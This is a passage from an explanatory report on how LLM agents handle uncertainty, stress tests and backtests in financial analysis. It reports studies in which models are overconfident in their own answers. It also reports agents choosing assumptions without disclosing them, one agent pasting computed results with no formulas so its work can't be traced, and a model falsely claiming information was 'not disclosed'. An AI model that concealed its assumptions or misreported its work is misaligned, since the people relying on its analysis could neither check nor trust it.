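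Nel also concludes that extended reasoning, where a model writes out long working before it answers, makes calibration worse. That conclusion is weak because it depends heavily on GPT-5.2's result of 0.395. The test also provides little evidence about markets, since only eight of the 300 questions were in the "Financials" category and 83 were about sport.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Psychologists have known about the same "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s. One explanation is that confidence responds only partly to difficulty, so accuracy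 falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

To isolate the effect of question difficulty, Michael and colleagues built the LifeEval test. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables provide the correct probability. On the hardest questions, which allowed a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

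The reasoning models were far better calibrated than the others on LifeEval. The five reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5%, an average score of 54.2% and a calibration error of 0.037. The six ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5%, an average score of 52.8% and a calibration error of 0.150. The confidence of the oldest, Claude Haiku 3, barely changed with the difficulty of the question. Some of this gap may exist because the chat models are smaller or older, but it is still evidence against the idea that reasoning damages calibration.

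It is also the most encouraging result for financial use, with one large reservation. Death rates are stable and well documented, so a model can learn them from its training text and work out the odds. It can't work out next year's correlation between shares and bonds in the same way. The hard-easy effect suggests that an agent will be most overconfident on such questions, where even the best forecaster does little better than chance. The agent may also be too hesitant about a figure it has copied correctly from a filing, and send an analyst to check it needlessly.

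### The effect of judging its own answer

An agent that writes a memo and then rates its confidence in the memo is assessing its own work. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how much this affects confidence. They gave six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, with the same question and answer in both versions.

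The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on whether the researchers asked for a percentage, asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high", or used the probability the model gave to the word "true". The difference was smaller for GPT-5.2, at 8 to 22 points.

The researchers asked for a confidence in each question's four options in turn. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. They totaled between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

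Much of the problem begins when developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this further training made models about 4 points more accurate on average but raised their calibration error by 13 points, measured from the probabilities the models gave to each option. Conversational formatting raised the error by almost 3 more points. One suspected reason is that the people or systems rating answers during training prefer ones that sound sure.

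Their remedy, which takes almost no extra work, is to present the model's answer as though the user had written it, then ask the model how confident it is in that answer. A developer could do this by passing an agent's finished memo to the model in a fresh conversation. This would make the confidence figures more realistic on average, but it may do less to identify bad memos, because the model's extra confidence in its own answers appeared whether they were right or wrong.

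The newest models in these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are well behind the agents that firms could use by October 2026, which may be better calibrated. A firm that wants to rely on an agent's probabilities would have to test the current model's calibration on the kind of question the firm asks.

### Do agents act on their own doubts?

A well-calibrated probability is useful only if the agent uses it to decide what to do. An agent that assigns a figure only a 60% chance of being correct can still put it in the memo, or it can abstain by declining to answer or passing the case to a person. The better choice depends on how serious a mistake would be.

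Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models take that cost into account. They told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, abstaining 0 points, and a wrong answer would lose λ points. They varied the penalty λ up to 100. A model with confidence c expects to earn c − (1 − c) × λ by answering, so it should answer only if

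c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is at least 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%.

The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer, even though their stated confidence stayed about the same. GPT-5-nano gave the clearest case on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With penalties of 10 or more, its confidence averaged 67.5%, far below the threshold for answering, but it followed its stated confidence in only 0.5% of cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, the ten models followed their stated confidence in 12% to 62% of cases. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

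Wang and colleagues then kept each model's answer and confidence, but used the formula instead of the model to decide whether the answer should count. At high penalties, this raised the scores of all ten models on both difficult tests. A firm could do the same with ordinary software that withholds any answer below a set confidence level.

This kind of rule depends on the confidence being roughly right, because a threshold can't stop a wrong answer given with 99% confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with high penalties for wrong answers, all ten models still had negative scores under the rule, so they would have done better by never answering. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91% on questions it nearly always got wrong.

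The study used exam questions with invented penalties, and most of its models were small or fast versions, not their developers' best. Two newer agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, declined to answer for about one figure in six in *NumTrace*, but that test didn't vary the consequences of a mistake, so it can't show whether they decline more often when more is at stake. Abstaining can also be an error, as when GPT-5.5 falsely stated in investment memos that information was "not disclosed".

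### Ways to estimate an agent's uncertainty

Asking the agent is only one way to find out how uncertain its answer is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods and explains why most of them work less well for agents than for chatbots. Researchers developed nearly all of them for a single question with a single answer, but an agent takes many steps, and each one depends on what came before.

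Stated confidence is the easiest method to use because it needs no access to the model's internals and adds only one short request to each step. However, models tend to give high, round numbers. An agent also bases its stated confidence on a context that it partly wrote itself, so an early mistake later looks like an established fact. Lin and colleagues report that overconfidence can grow over many steps. The pension fund's agent could reasonably be very sure of its VaR calculation, because by then the wrong correlation is one of the inputs. A change in the market worsens this overconfidence if the agent's idea of normal behaviour comes from training text or price histories that predate the change.

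Repeated sampling runs the same task several times and measures how much the answers agree. Better versions first group the answers by meaning, because two answers can say the same thing in different words. Repeated sampling could help the pension fund a good deal. If 14 of 20 runs use the period with a correlation of −0.3 and six use one with +0.5, the disagreement shows that the memo left out a choice of period.

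Comparing repeated runs of an agent can't reveal an error that every run shares, such as picking the same calm decade of market data, so the runs may still agree after the market changes. Using several different models helps only as far as their errors differ. Running a long task twenty times costs about twenty times as much as running it once, and the results may differ because a data vendor updated its prices between runs, not because of uncertainty in the model. It is also hard to decide when two actions are the same, since different database queries can return identical holdings and a repeated query can return different holdings a day later.

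Other methods look for warning signs in the trace, such as failed tool calls, conflicting search results or repeated changes of plan. A developer labels many past runs as successes or failures, then fits a statistical model that predicts failure from these signs. Lin and colleagues report that one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, produced calibrated estimates on eight benchmarks. Developers can also look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, but firms that rent a model over the internet usually can't see that activity.

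Methods that predict failure from an agent's trace are easy to overrate. Long runs fail more often, so a score that only tracks run length can appear to predict failure. Few runs reach the late steps without an error, which leaves little data to learn from at those steps, where the estimate matters most. The trace also records only the agent's work, not the state of the market. An agent can retrieve ten years of prices without error and calculate correctly from them even when those years no longer resemble the present.

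Conformal prediction uses an agent's past errors to build a range with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the outcome. Suppose the agent has made 99 earlier forecasts of monthly returns. The analyst measures how far each one missed, sorts the misses from smallest to largest, and takes the 80th. If that miss is 4 percentage points, the range for the next month is the new forecast plus or minus 4 points. This range will contain the outcome with a probability of at least 80%, however bad the agent is at forecasting, because a worse agent gets a wider range.

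The guarantee holds only if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Markets break this condition whenever they move from calm to crisis. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and suddenly double in size, an 80% range built on the old errors will contain the outcome only about 48% of the time. Some versions adjust the range as new results arrive, but only after forecasts have missed. For a monthly forecast, the adjustment could take much of the crisis.

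An agent's steps also violate the condition, because each one depends on the agent's own earlier decisions. A range that works for the first step of a task may not work for the tenth. Ghosh and Devarakonda list changing regimes among the basic hazards of testing in finance, because patterns that a model has memorised then stop being useful.

### Why confidence in each step doesn't add up

We can estimate the reliability of a whole analysis by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps, if we assume that the steps are independent. The earlier figure of 77% for five steps at 95% each relies on this assumption.

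Lin and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent is perfectly calibrated at every step, yet multiplying its stated probabilities gives the wrong chance of overall success. The agent has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and it correctly states 50% for both. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if a single coin toss decides both steps, the real chance depends on how the outcomes are linked. If heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, the chance is 50%. If heads makes only the first succeed and tails makes only the second succeed, the chance is zero.

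For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between success at one step and success at the other. With five steps at 95%, the chance that all five succeed can lie anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap. So the 77% is close to the worst case. In an experiment with simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that errors did tend to cluster in the same runs, and that multiplication made the agents look less reliable than they were.

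That is mildly good news, but the multiplication used the true success rate of each step. An agent's stated confidence may be well above that rate, and the excess compounds over a long task, so we can't assume that agents' own confidence figures err on the safe side.

Another of their experiments tested an agent's stated probabilities directly. The agent, built on the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, answered 300 questions that required looking things up in several articles, in at most six steps each. At every step it gave the probability that its final answer would be right. It succeeded on 65.7% of the questions, and its estimates had a calibration error of 0.125.

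Lin and colleagues then applied a standard correction, which adjusts each stated probability to match how often it proved right in other runs. This reduced the overall calibration error to 0.028. However, the corrected probabilities were no better than the originals at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. In a pair with one of each, the successful run had the higher probability about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The calibration error at the worst step was still 0.26. A firm that checked only the overall error would miss both problems.

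Across all the experiments, which covered four models, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a simple baseline based only on the number of steps the agent had taken. The researchers warn that the experiments demonstrated a measurement method on a few models and tasks, and don't support conclusions about agents in general.

### Deciding when to stop

Even a perfect estimate of the risk of failure doesn't settle whether an agent should carry on. Lin and colleagues adopt a measure called intervention advantage, the expected benefit of stepping in now minus the expected benefit of letting the agent continue. Two tasks with the same 20% risk of failure can have very different intervention advantages. If an agent may have used the wrong correlation in a draft memo, the fund can wait for the draft and check it. If the same doubt arises just before the agent sends an order to sell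 23 million of assets, waiting could be expensive, because the fund may not be able to buy them back at the same price.

The right response also depends on the source of the doubt, which a single confidence figure such as 70% doesn't show. If the analyst's word "severe" could mean several things, the agent should ask. If it lacks the latest holdings, it should retrieve them. If it has everything it needs and next year's returns are still unpredictable, neither step will help, and it should widen the range it reports.

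## How can an agent's stress test rest on assumptions nobody has checked?

Even if an agent widens its range for next year's return, the range covers only the outcomes it treats as reasonably likely. A stress test instead assumes a severe event and estimates how much the portfolio would lose. The agent doesn't need to estimate the event's probability, so calibration matters less. The weak point is the assumptions that link the event to the loss, because the agent can make any of them without telling the reader.

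### The parts of a stress test

Suppose the pension fund's analyst asks only for the loss in a "severe downturn". The agent has to make a choice for every row below before it can calculate the loss.

| Part | What an agent may fill in silently | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A recession in which central banks cut interest rates | A list of the events that would hurt this fund most, including inflation and rising rates |
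| Size of the shocks | A round number, such as a 30% fall in shares | The worst falls on record over the same length of time |
| How the shocks move together | Bonds rise when shares fall | The correlation in several periods, including years of high inflation |
| Effect on each holding | The fund's bonds move like a general bond index | The maturities of the bonds the fund owns |
| Liquidity | The fund can sell at the quoted price | Trading volumes and price discounts in past crises |
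| Time horizon | The loss happens over a year, or no period at all | The dates on which the fund needs cash to pay pensions |
| Management's response | Managers sell early, or hold everything | The fund's written rules and its managers' past behaviour |

A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when interest rates rise by one percentage point. If the fund's bonds have a duration of 15, a one-point rise loses the fund 15% of 40 million, or 6 million. If the agent uses the duration of a general government bond index, which is 6, it will estimate a loss of only 2.4 million. The fund's own records would show which duration is correct.

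How extreme a shock is depends on the period over which it happens. Shares with a volatility of 20% a year have a volatility of about 10% a quarter, if one quarter's return doesn't affect the next. A 30% fall is then 1.5 standard deviations over a year but 3 over a quarter. If an agent writes "equities fall 30%" without giving a period, the reader can't tell whether the scenario is a bad year or a rare crash.

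An agent can easily understate a loss through its assumptions about how managers will respond. Suppose it assumes that the managers sell half the shares once prices have dropped 15%, and that prices go on to fall 30% in all. Half of the 60 million loses 15% and the other half loses 30%, so the fund loses 13.5 million on its shares instead of 18 million. The lower figure also assumes liquidity, meaning that the fund can sell quickly without accepting a much lower price. If buyers pay 5% less than the quoted price, the sale costs another 1.3 million, and the discount could be larger if many other investors are selling.

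### How the bond assumption changes the loss

In a simpler version, the managers sell nothing and shares fall 30%. The fund loses 18 million on its shares, and its total loss also depends on how the bonds perform.

If bonds rise 8%, the fund gains 3.2 million on them and loses 14.8 million overall. If bonds fall 15%, it loses 6 million on them and 24 million overall, a 62% larger loss. Shares would have to fall by about 45% for the fund to lose 24 million while bonds rose 8%.

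Both assumptions are plausible. Bonds often gain in a recession, when central banks cut interest rates, but in 2022 shares and long-dated government bonds both fell sharply as rates rose. The fund and these percentages are illustrative.

The fund's pension obligations can change which of the two cases is worse. Suppose the obligations are worth 100 million and change in value by the same percentage as the bonds. When bonds rise 8%, the obligations grow by 8 million, and the gap between what the fund owns and what it owes worsens by 22.8 million. When bonds fall 15%, the obligations shrink by 15 million, and the gap worsens by only 9 million. An agent that looks only at the investments would therefore warn the committee about the fall in bonds, even though the rise leaves the fund worse off.

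### Which scenario is more plausible?

An agent could defend its choice of scenario by showing that it is the more plausible of the two. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, which extends the idea of "how many standard deviations from average" to several shocks at once:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of shocks, μ is the list of average returns, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that combines the volatilities and correlations. A larger distance means a less plausible scenario. With only two shocks, the formula becomes

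d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two shocks, each divided by its own volatility, and ρ is the correlation. This version takes the average returns as zero.

Suppose shares have a volatility of 20% and bonds 10%. The fall in shares is then 1.5 standard deviations, and bonds either rise by 0.8 standard deviations or fall by 1.5.

| Correlation | Distance if bonds rise 8% (loss of 14.8 million) | Distance if bonds fall 15% (loss of 24 million) |
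|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.54 | 2.54 |
| +0.3 | 1.99 | 1.86 |

If returns follow a bell curve and the correlation is −0.3, the smaller loss is more than seven times as likely as the larger one. At +0.3, the larger loss is slightly more likely. The two are equally likely at about +0.23.

The check is therefore only as reliable as the correlation it uses. If an agent picks a calm decade, concludes that bonds protect the fund, and then tests the scenario's plausibility with the same decade's correlation, the test will confirm its choice. The two steps look like independent evidence, but both assume that the decade's correlation still holds.

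The distance also measures only how unusual a scenario is, not how harmful, so a 30% rise in shares with a 15% rise in bonds gets the same score as falls of the same size. And because real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve implies, a large distance doesn't prove that a scenario is negligible.

### What does a language model do with "severe"?

*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) tested how language models fill in the details of a severe scenario. A revised version reports runs from August 2026 with two compact models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Meta's older Llama-3.1-8B.

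The system covers the G7 countries. For each one, software writes a short profile from the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation for 2027. It can add as many as 20 news headlines, and it can retrieve the three most relevant country profiles for the prompt. The model then writes a scenario for the end of 2027, with an explanation, a list of exposed industries, and figures for growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate.

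Ordinary software then subtracts the forecasts from the language model's figures to get the shocks, and converts them into portfolio losses with a fixed formula. Because the language model doesn't choose its own steps or tools, this setup tests only one part of an agent's work.

Soleimani wrote 30 prompts and used each one for seven countries, with and without retrieval and news, which gave 840 scenarios per run. Each prompt described a kind of crisis and suggested a rough range for how far growth should fall short of the forecast. The shortfalls GPT-5.6-luna generated averaged 3.85 percentage points. At each of the three severity levels, the average was within 0.2 points of the middle of the suggested range, even though Soleimani had instructed the model not to default to the middle.

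Soleimani then removed the ranges and ran the prompts again. The average shortfall dropped to 2.20 points, and the scenarios became much more alike. The model still labelled 95% of them "severe", so a reader who saw only the label could not tell that the recessions had become much milder.

This is the best available evidence that a language model will choose the size of a shock on its own, and that the shock it chooses may be mild. The evidence comes from a single run of one compact model with its reasoning turned off, so a stronger agent might do better. Nobody knows which set of recessions was more realistic, because Soleimani had no outside standard to compare them with.

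In the group of scenarios with the deepest recessions, GPT-5.6-luna had central banks cutting rates by 0.7 points on average, which tends to help bonds like those the pension fund holds. But in the ten scenarios with the worst losses, rates rose by 1.5 to 3.5 points while growth collapsed. All ten came from the same prompt, about a currency crisis in emerging markets. If Soleimani had left out that prompt, the results would not have included the most damaging combinations.

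### From a recession to a loss

The main test portfolio held 60% US shares, 30% US government bonds and 10% gold. To convert a recession into a fall in share prices, Soleimani assumed that each percentage point of lost growth takes 3.5% off shares. The average recession would then take about 13% off shares through lost growth alone. Assuming 2% instead would make the fall about 8%, and assuming 5% would make it about 19%.

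No evidence supports 3.5% over the alternatives. Soleimani tried to estimate the figure from 43 quarters of US data, but the estimate had the wrong sign and its margin of error included zero. Soleimani reports this failure and calls the results conditional scores instead of measurements of risk, but an agent's memo might show only the final loss.

The comparison with ordinary risk measures also depends on how the portfolio's normal VaR is estimated. Soleimani compared the same scenarios with three estimates. On average, the scenarios' 95% VaR over one quarter was 3.94 times the estimate from resampled price history, 2.55 times a standard estimate that gives more weight to recent days, and 2.43 times one from a GARCH model, which lets volatility change over time.

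The simulated losses beyond VaR deserve more suspicion. Expected shortfall was 1.86 times VaR in the price history but only about 1.15 times in the simulated scenarios. Soleimani points out that the simulation made the typical outcome worse without reproducing the extreme losses that sometimes occur in real markets.

### Checks that pass almost everything

Soleimani's plausibility filter rejected scenarios with extreme or contradictory figures, such as inflation above 20%. It rejected only two of GPT-5.6-luna's 840 scenarios. A scenario that passes has the right format and doesn't obviously contradict itself, but no economist judged whether the scenarios were realistic.

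A simple arithmetic check found many errors that the filter had missed. The models had to state both the new level of each figure and its change from the forecast, so software could compare the two. GPT-5.6-luna's figures always agreed, but Llama-3.1-8B's were inconsistent by more than half a percentage point in about 90% of the scenarios that had passed the filter.

Reading the explanations wouldn't have revealed this, and it might not reveal how severe a scenario is. Soleimani used a separate language model to score how serious each explanation sounded. For the two more severe levels, which made up nearly three quarters of GPT-5.6-luna's scenarios, the score was almost unrelated to the size of the recession. Nobody had checked the scoring model against human judgement, so the real relationship may be stronger. Even so, an investment committee takes a risk if it discusses the explanation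 without checking the numbers, because an alarming explanation can accompany a mild recession.

When Soleimani repeated the GPT-5.6-luna run with identical settings, only 54% of the growth shocks were the same, but the average VaR multiple changed by less than 0.01. A firm could reasonably rely on the average being stable, but couldn't expect to regenerate a particular scenario its committee had discussed. This stability is also little evidence that the average is right, because both runs used the same prompts and the same 3.5% assumption.

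Retrieval made no detectable difference to the losses, but the retrieved text had almost no way to affect them in this system, so the finding isn't evidence against retrieval in general.

### Do agents examine the assumptions in their own models?

Tests that have agents build complete financial models give more direct evidence about agents, but they mostly cover company valuations and budgets rather than stress tests.

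*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 agents on valuing companies. Each agent received three years of accounts and had to build a spreadsheet that forecast the company's finances and converted the forecast into a share price. The researchers scored construction (such as whether the balance sheet balanced) separately from financial judgement (such as whether the assumptions suited the company).

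All 24 agents were better at construction. The median gap was 26 percentage points. The best agent, built on Claude Fable 5, passed 93% of the construction checks and 78% of the judgement checks. Senior human analysts passed 92.5% and 88.9%, so judgement wasn't simply harder for everyone. (The people also had more time. They typically spent more than three hours on a task, while the agents had a limit of 30 minutes.)

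Only 9% of the models passed the check for a sensitivity analysis of operating drivers, which recalculates the result with different assumptions about the business itself, such as its sales growth. By comparison, 98% used the right definition of free cash flow. The agents could apply the standard formula but rarely tested what would happen if the inputs were wrong.

The agents' discount rates suggest the same weakness. A discount rate converts future cash flows into their value today and should reflect the company's risk. About 40% of the agents' rates were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in professional spreadsheets. A round number isn't necessarily wrong, and the agents ranked companies by risk about as consistently as professionals did. But the high share of round numbers suggests that agents often pick a conventional figure where a professional would calculate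 one.

Such assumptions rarely have a single correct answer. When Lu and colleagues compared professional models of the same company, the discount rates differed by a median of about 1.5 percentage points. No two models built on the same year's accounts agreed on the share price to within 10%. A reviewer therefore can't reject an agent's assumption just because it differs from the firm's own, but must ask what supports it.

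Giving agents the assumptions doesn't remove the problem. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the assumptions and instructions for 101 spreadsheet tasks. In results from October 2026, the best agent passed 16% of them. The rate was low partly because the standard included clear layout as well as correct answers. But the agents also scored below 60% for accuracy on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, mostly because they misread instructions or lacked professional judgement. For instance, one compared a profit figure that included other income with a budget figure that left it out.

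Agents can also make assumptions impossible to find. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark that includes scenario analysis, describes a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows in which an agent calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them in as plain numbers. The numbers were right, but the spreadsheet contained no formulas showing how the agent got them. A manager who changed an assumption in a spreadsheet like this would see no change in the result and might conclude that the assumption didn't matter.

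Correcting a poor financial model can take longer than building a new one. Expert graders in *FrontierFinance* (2026) gave financial models built by humans an average of 77.2%, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4's and 61.8% for Claude Opus 4.6's. The graders found that some of the agents' models needed rebuilding from scratch, even when the results pointed in the right direction. Both language models predate the best ones available by October 2026.

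### What researchers have and haven't tested

None of these studies gave an agent a real portfolio, asked for a stress test in ordinary words, and recorded which assumptions it made without disclosing them. The evidence supports narrower claims:

- one language model wrote milder recessions when the prompt didn't specify their size, and still called them severe;
- agents that value companies rarely test their assumptions about the business, and often choose round discount rates;
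- some agents build spreadsheets that hide the calculation.

The rest is inference from how stress tests work. An agent could plausibly assume bonds protect the fund, leave out the pension obligations or ignore the cost of selling, but nobody has measured how often this happens. The size of the damage is more certain because it follows from arithmetic. Any analyst who assumes the bonds will gain 8% when they fall 15% understates the fund's investment loss by 9.2 million.

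People also make this kind of mistake without language models. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, held large amounts of long-dated bonds, and its own models showed that rising interest rates would hurt it. In April 2022 it changed the models to assume that customers would keep their deposits in the bank for longer. This lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 found that the change was poorly supported, partly because the bank's deposits had grown so quickly that it had little relevant history. Customers withdrew 42 billion dollars on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

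The bank's assumption was at least a deliberate change that an examiner could find and question. If an agent uses a similar assumption by default, the only record may be a line of code in its trace.

### Writing the assumptions down

An assumptions register is a table that lists every assumption behind a result, where it came from, and how much it matters. For the pension fund's loss of 14.8 million, part of it might look like this:

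| Assumption | Agent's entry | Basis | Result if the entry changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in shares | 30% | Agent's choice, because the request said only "severe" | 40% fall: loss of 20.8 million |
| Change in bonds | +8% | Prices from a decade when bonds rose as shares fell | 15% fall: loss of 24 million |
| Sales during the fall | None | Agent's choice | Half the shares sold after a 15% fall: loss of 10.3 million |
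| Pension obligations | Left out | Not mentioned in the request | Included: gap worsens by 22.8 million |

The firm should decide on the rows before the agent starts. If the agent chooses them, it can leave out assumptions it missed, such as the pension obligations. With fixed rows, ordinary software can block the memo until every row has an entry and a source.

Lu and colleagues similarly required each agent to submit a file that gave a source for every key assumption, and software capped the agent's score if a source didn't exist. This catches invented sources but not badly chosen ones, so somebody independent still has to judge whether the years behind the correlation of −0.3 are a good guide to the next downturn.

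Spreadsheets need the same discipline. Poeltl and colleagues list some conventions that professionals use, such as keeping key assumptions in one place and never typing a number directly into a formula. They also recall that when Barclays bought assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, confusion over a junior associate's spreadsheet led it to buy 179 more assets than it intended.

### Changing one assumption at a time, and then together

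A sensitivity run repeats the calculation with a different assumption. Once the agent has set up the model, ordinary software can do this in seconds. The table gives the pension fund's loss, in millions, for nine combinations of assumptions.

| | Bonds rise 8% | Bonds unchanged | Bonds fall 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares fall 20% | 8.8 | 12 | 18 |
| Shares fall 30% | 14.8 | 18 | 24 |
| Shares fall 40% | 20.8 | 24 | 30 |

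If the agent varies only the assumed fall in share prices, the loss ranges from 8.8 million to 20.8 million. The committee might take 20.8 million as the worst case, although the full table shows losses of up to 30 million. The agent should therefore vary several assumptions together when a single event could make them all wrong.

Sensitivity runs also show which assumptions a reviewer can safely ignore. Soleimani worried that data from the 2008 financial crisis was missing for one of the funds in the study, but leaving the crisis out entirely changed the average results by less than 0.2%. By contrast, raising the assumed effect of growth on shares from 2% to 5% increased the average VaR multiple from about 3.5 to 4.6, so a reviewer with limited time should check the growth assumption.

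The ranges an agent uses in a sensitivity analysis are assumptions too. If it tests bond returns only from +4% to +8%, it will report that the bond assumption hardly matters. A firm can avoid this by setting the ranges itself, using the best and worst periods on record.

### Starting from ruin

A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable outcome and looks for the events most likely to cause it, so the agent can't choose a mild scenario. Suppose the employer that backs the pension fund can cover investment losses of up to 24 million, and any larger loss would mean cutting pensions. The test would then look for the events most likely to make the fund lose more than 24 million.

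Many combinations of shocks would do it. The most plausible is the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. With the same volatilities as before, the answer again depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | Most plausible way to lose 24 million | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Shares fall 39.5%, bonds fall 0.7% | 2.10 |
| +0.3 | Shares fall 33.6%, bonds fall 9.7% | 1.75 |

The method makes the doubtful assumption easier to discuss, though it doesn't remove it. The first row describes a stock market crash in which bonds offer no protection. The second looks more like a return of high inflation. A committee can ask whether it is prepared for both without knowing what a covariance matrix is.

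A firm may have very few past examples of a loss large enough to study. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, June 2026) offers a way to construct scenarios for such losses using large-deviations theory, the mathematics of rare events. According to this theory, when a very large loss happens, it nearly always happens in one of the least unlikely ways. Deo defines a plausible stress scenario as one close to these likeliest causes, basing the definition on the data and the portfolio rather than an expert's list of crises.

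The procedure takes past observations of the risk factors and stretches them. If z_j is the size of factor j in one observation and s is a number greater than 1, the new value is

z_j × s^(k_j), where k_j = log(1 + z_j) / log(1 + largest z in that observation)

The largest factor is multiplied by s and smaller ones by less. For example, with s = 2, factors of 10 and 2 become 20 and about 2.7. The software then calculates the loss for each stretched observation and keeps the observations whose loss exceeds the chosen threshold. Deo proves that, for sufficiently extreme losses, this preserves the most likely causes while making large losses much more common in the sample.

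Deo tested the method on simulated networks of insurers and banks, using samples of 250 to 1,000 observations. One test covered losses so large that they occur only once in a thousand cases. A common alternative, which links the factors through bell-curve correlations, produced no losses that large in 100,000 scenarios. Deo's method produced enough to match the true pattern closely.

The method may work less well on real portfolios, because the proof assumes that extreme values of each factor become rare fairly quickly, which may not hold for market prices. The method also preserves whatever relationships are in the data. If the pension fund supplied only observations from years when bonds rose as shares fell, the stretched versions would show the same pattern with larger moves.

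In Soleimani's system, the prompt largely determined how severe the recession was, whereas Deo's method starts from a loss and derives the shocks from the data. Neither method needs a language model to set the severity. Soleimani concludes that a regulator or risk committee should set it, and that the language model should suggest how the damage might spread and which industries it might reach. The pension fund could use an agent this way by giving it the second row of the table above and asking what might cause shares and bonds to fall together.

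### The Basel Committee's principles

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published nine stress-testing principles in 2018. They predate LLM agents and address banks and their supervisors, but several apply directly to the pension fund's problem. Under these principles, stress tests should cover the material risks and be severe enough, data should be accurate and detailed, and models should suit their purpose. The models, the results and the whole framework should also be regularly reviewed and challenged.

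Asking an agent for a "severe" scenario isn't enough to ensure adequate severity. The committee should specify the size of the shocks, or the loss to explain, before the agent begins. To meet the demand for good data, it should also give the agent details of the fund's actual bonds and pension obligations, so that the agent doesn't substitute a general index or leave the obligations out.

Another principle is that firms should use stress tests to inform their decisions. The pension fund could agree in advance to reconsider its 60/40 split if the loss in any of the nine combinations exceeds 20 million. The committee would have left the portfolio alone based on the agent's first answer of 14.8 million, but the full table would require it to reconsider, because four of the nine losses are above the limit.

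## Do backtests and benchmark scores show that an agent is reliable?

A stress test describes events that may never happen, so the pension fund can't rely on later events to check whether its agent was right. A record of returns looks like firmer evidence, and developers often produce one with a backtest, which calculates what a strategy would have earned on past market data.

Backtesting software tests an agent on 2022 by giving it the prices and news up to the first trading day, recording its orders, and filling them at the prices that followed. It then moves forward a day and repeats the process. At the end of the year, the developer compares the account's return with that of an index, such as the S&P 500 for large US companies.

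A backtest's result is valid only if every decision used only information available on its date. A fixed rule, such as buying a share when it rises above its average price over the last 200 days, meets this condition easily. A language model may not, because its training text can include what happened after that date.

### When the future leaks into the test

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this memory by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any market data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

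Hiding company names makes it harder for a model to use its memory. In one example from *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a model recommended buying more of a Chinese share that it called a "defensive blue-chip". When the researchers hid the ticker and supplied the same numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. The original recommendation therefore didn't come from the numbers alone. The model may have remembered the share's later price, or it may have used legitimate knowledge of the company's business.

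An agent's tools can also give it information from after the date being tested. The position paper *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that websites edit articles but keep the original publication date, and that search engines rank old pages partly by how important they later turned out to be. It cites a case where searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned material shaped by the events at the US Capitol in 2021.

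Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with that day's 16:00 closing price. Even this gap of a few minutes can make an agent seem good at reading the news. Using 2026 data, Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share for one day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when it could use each headline only after publication and traded at the next morning's opening price.

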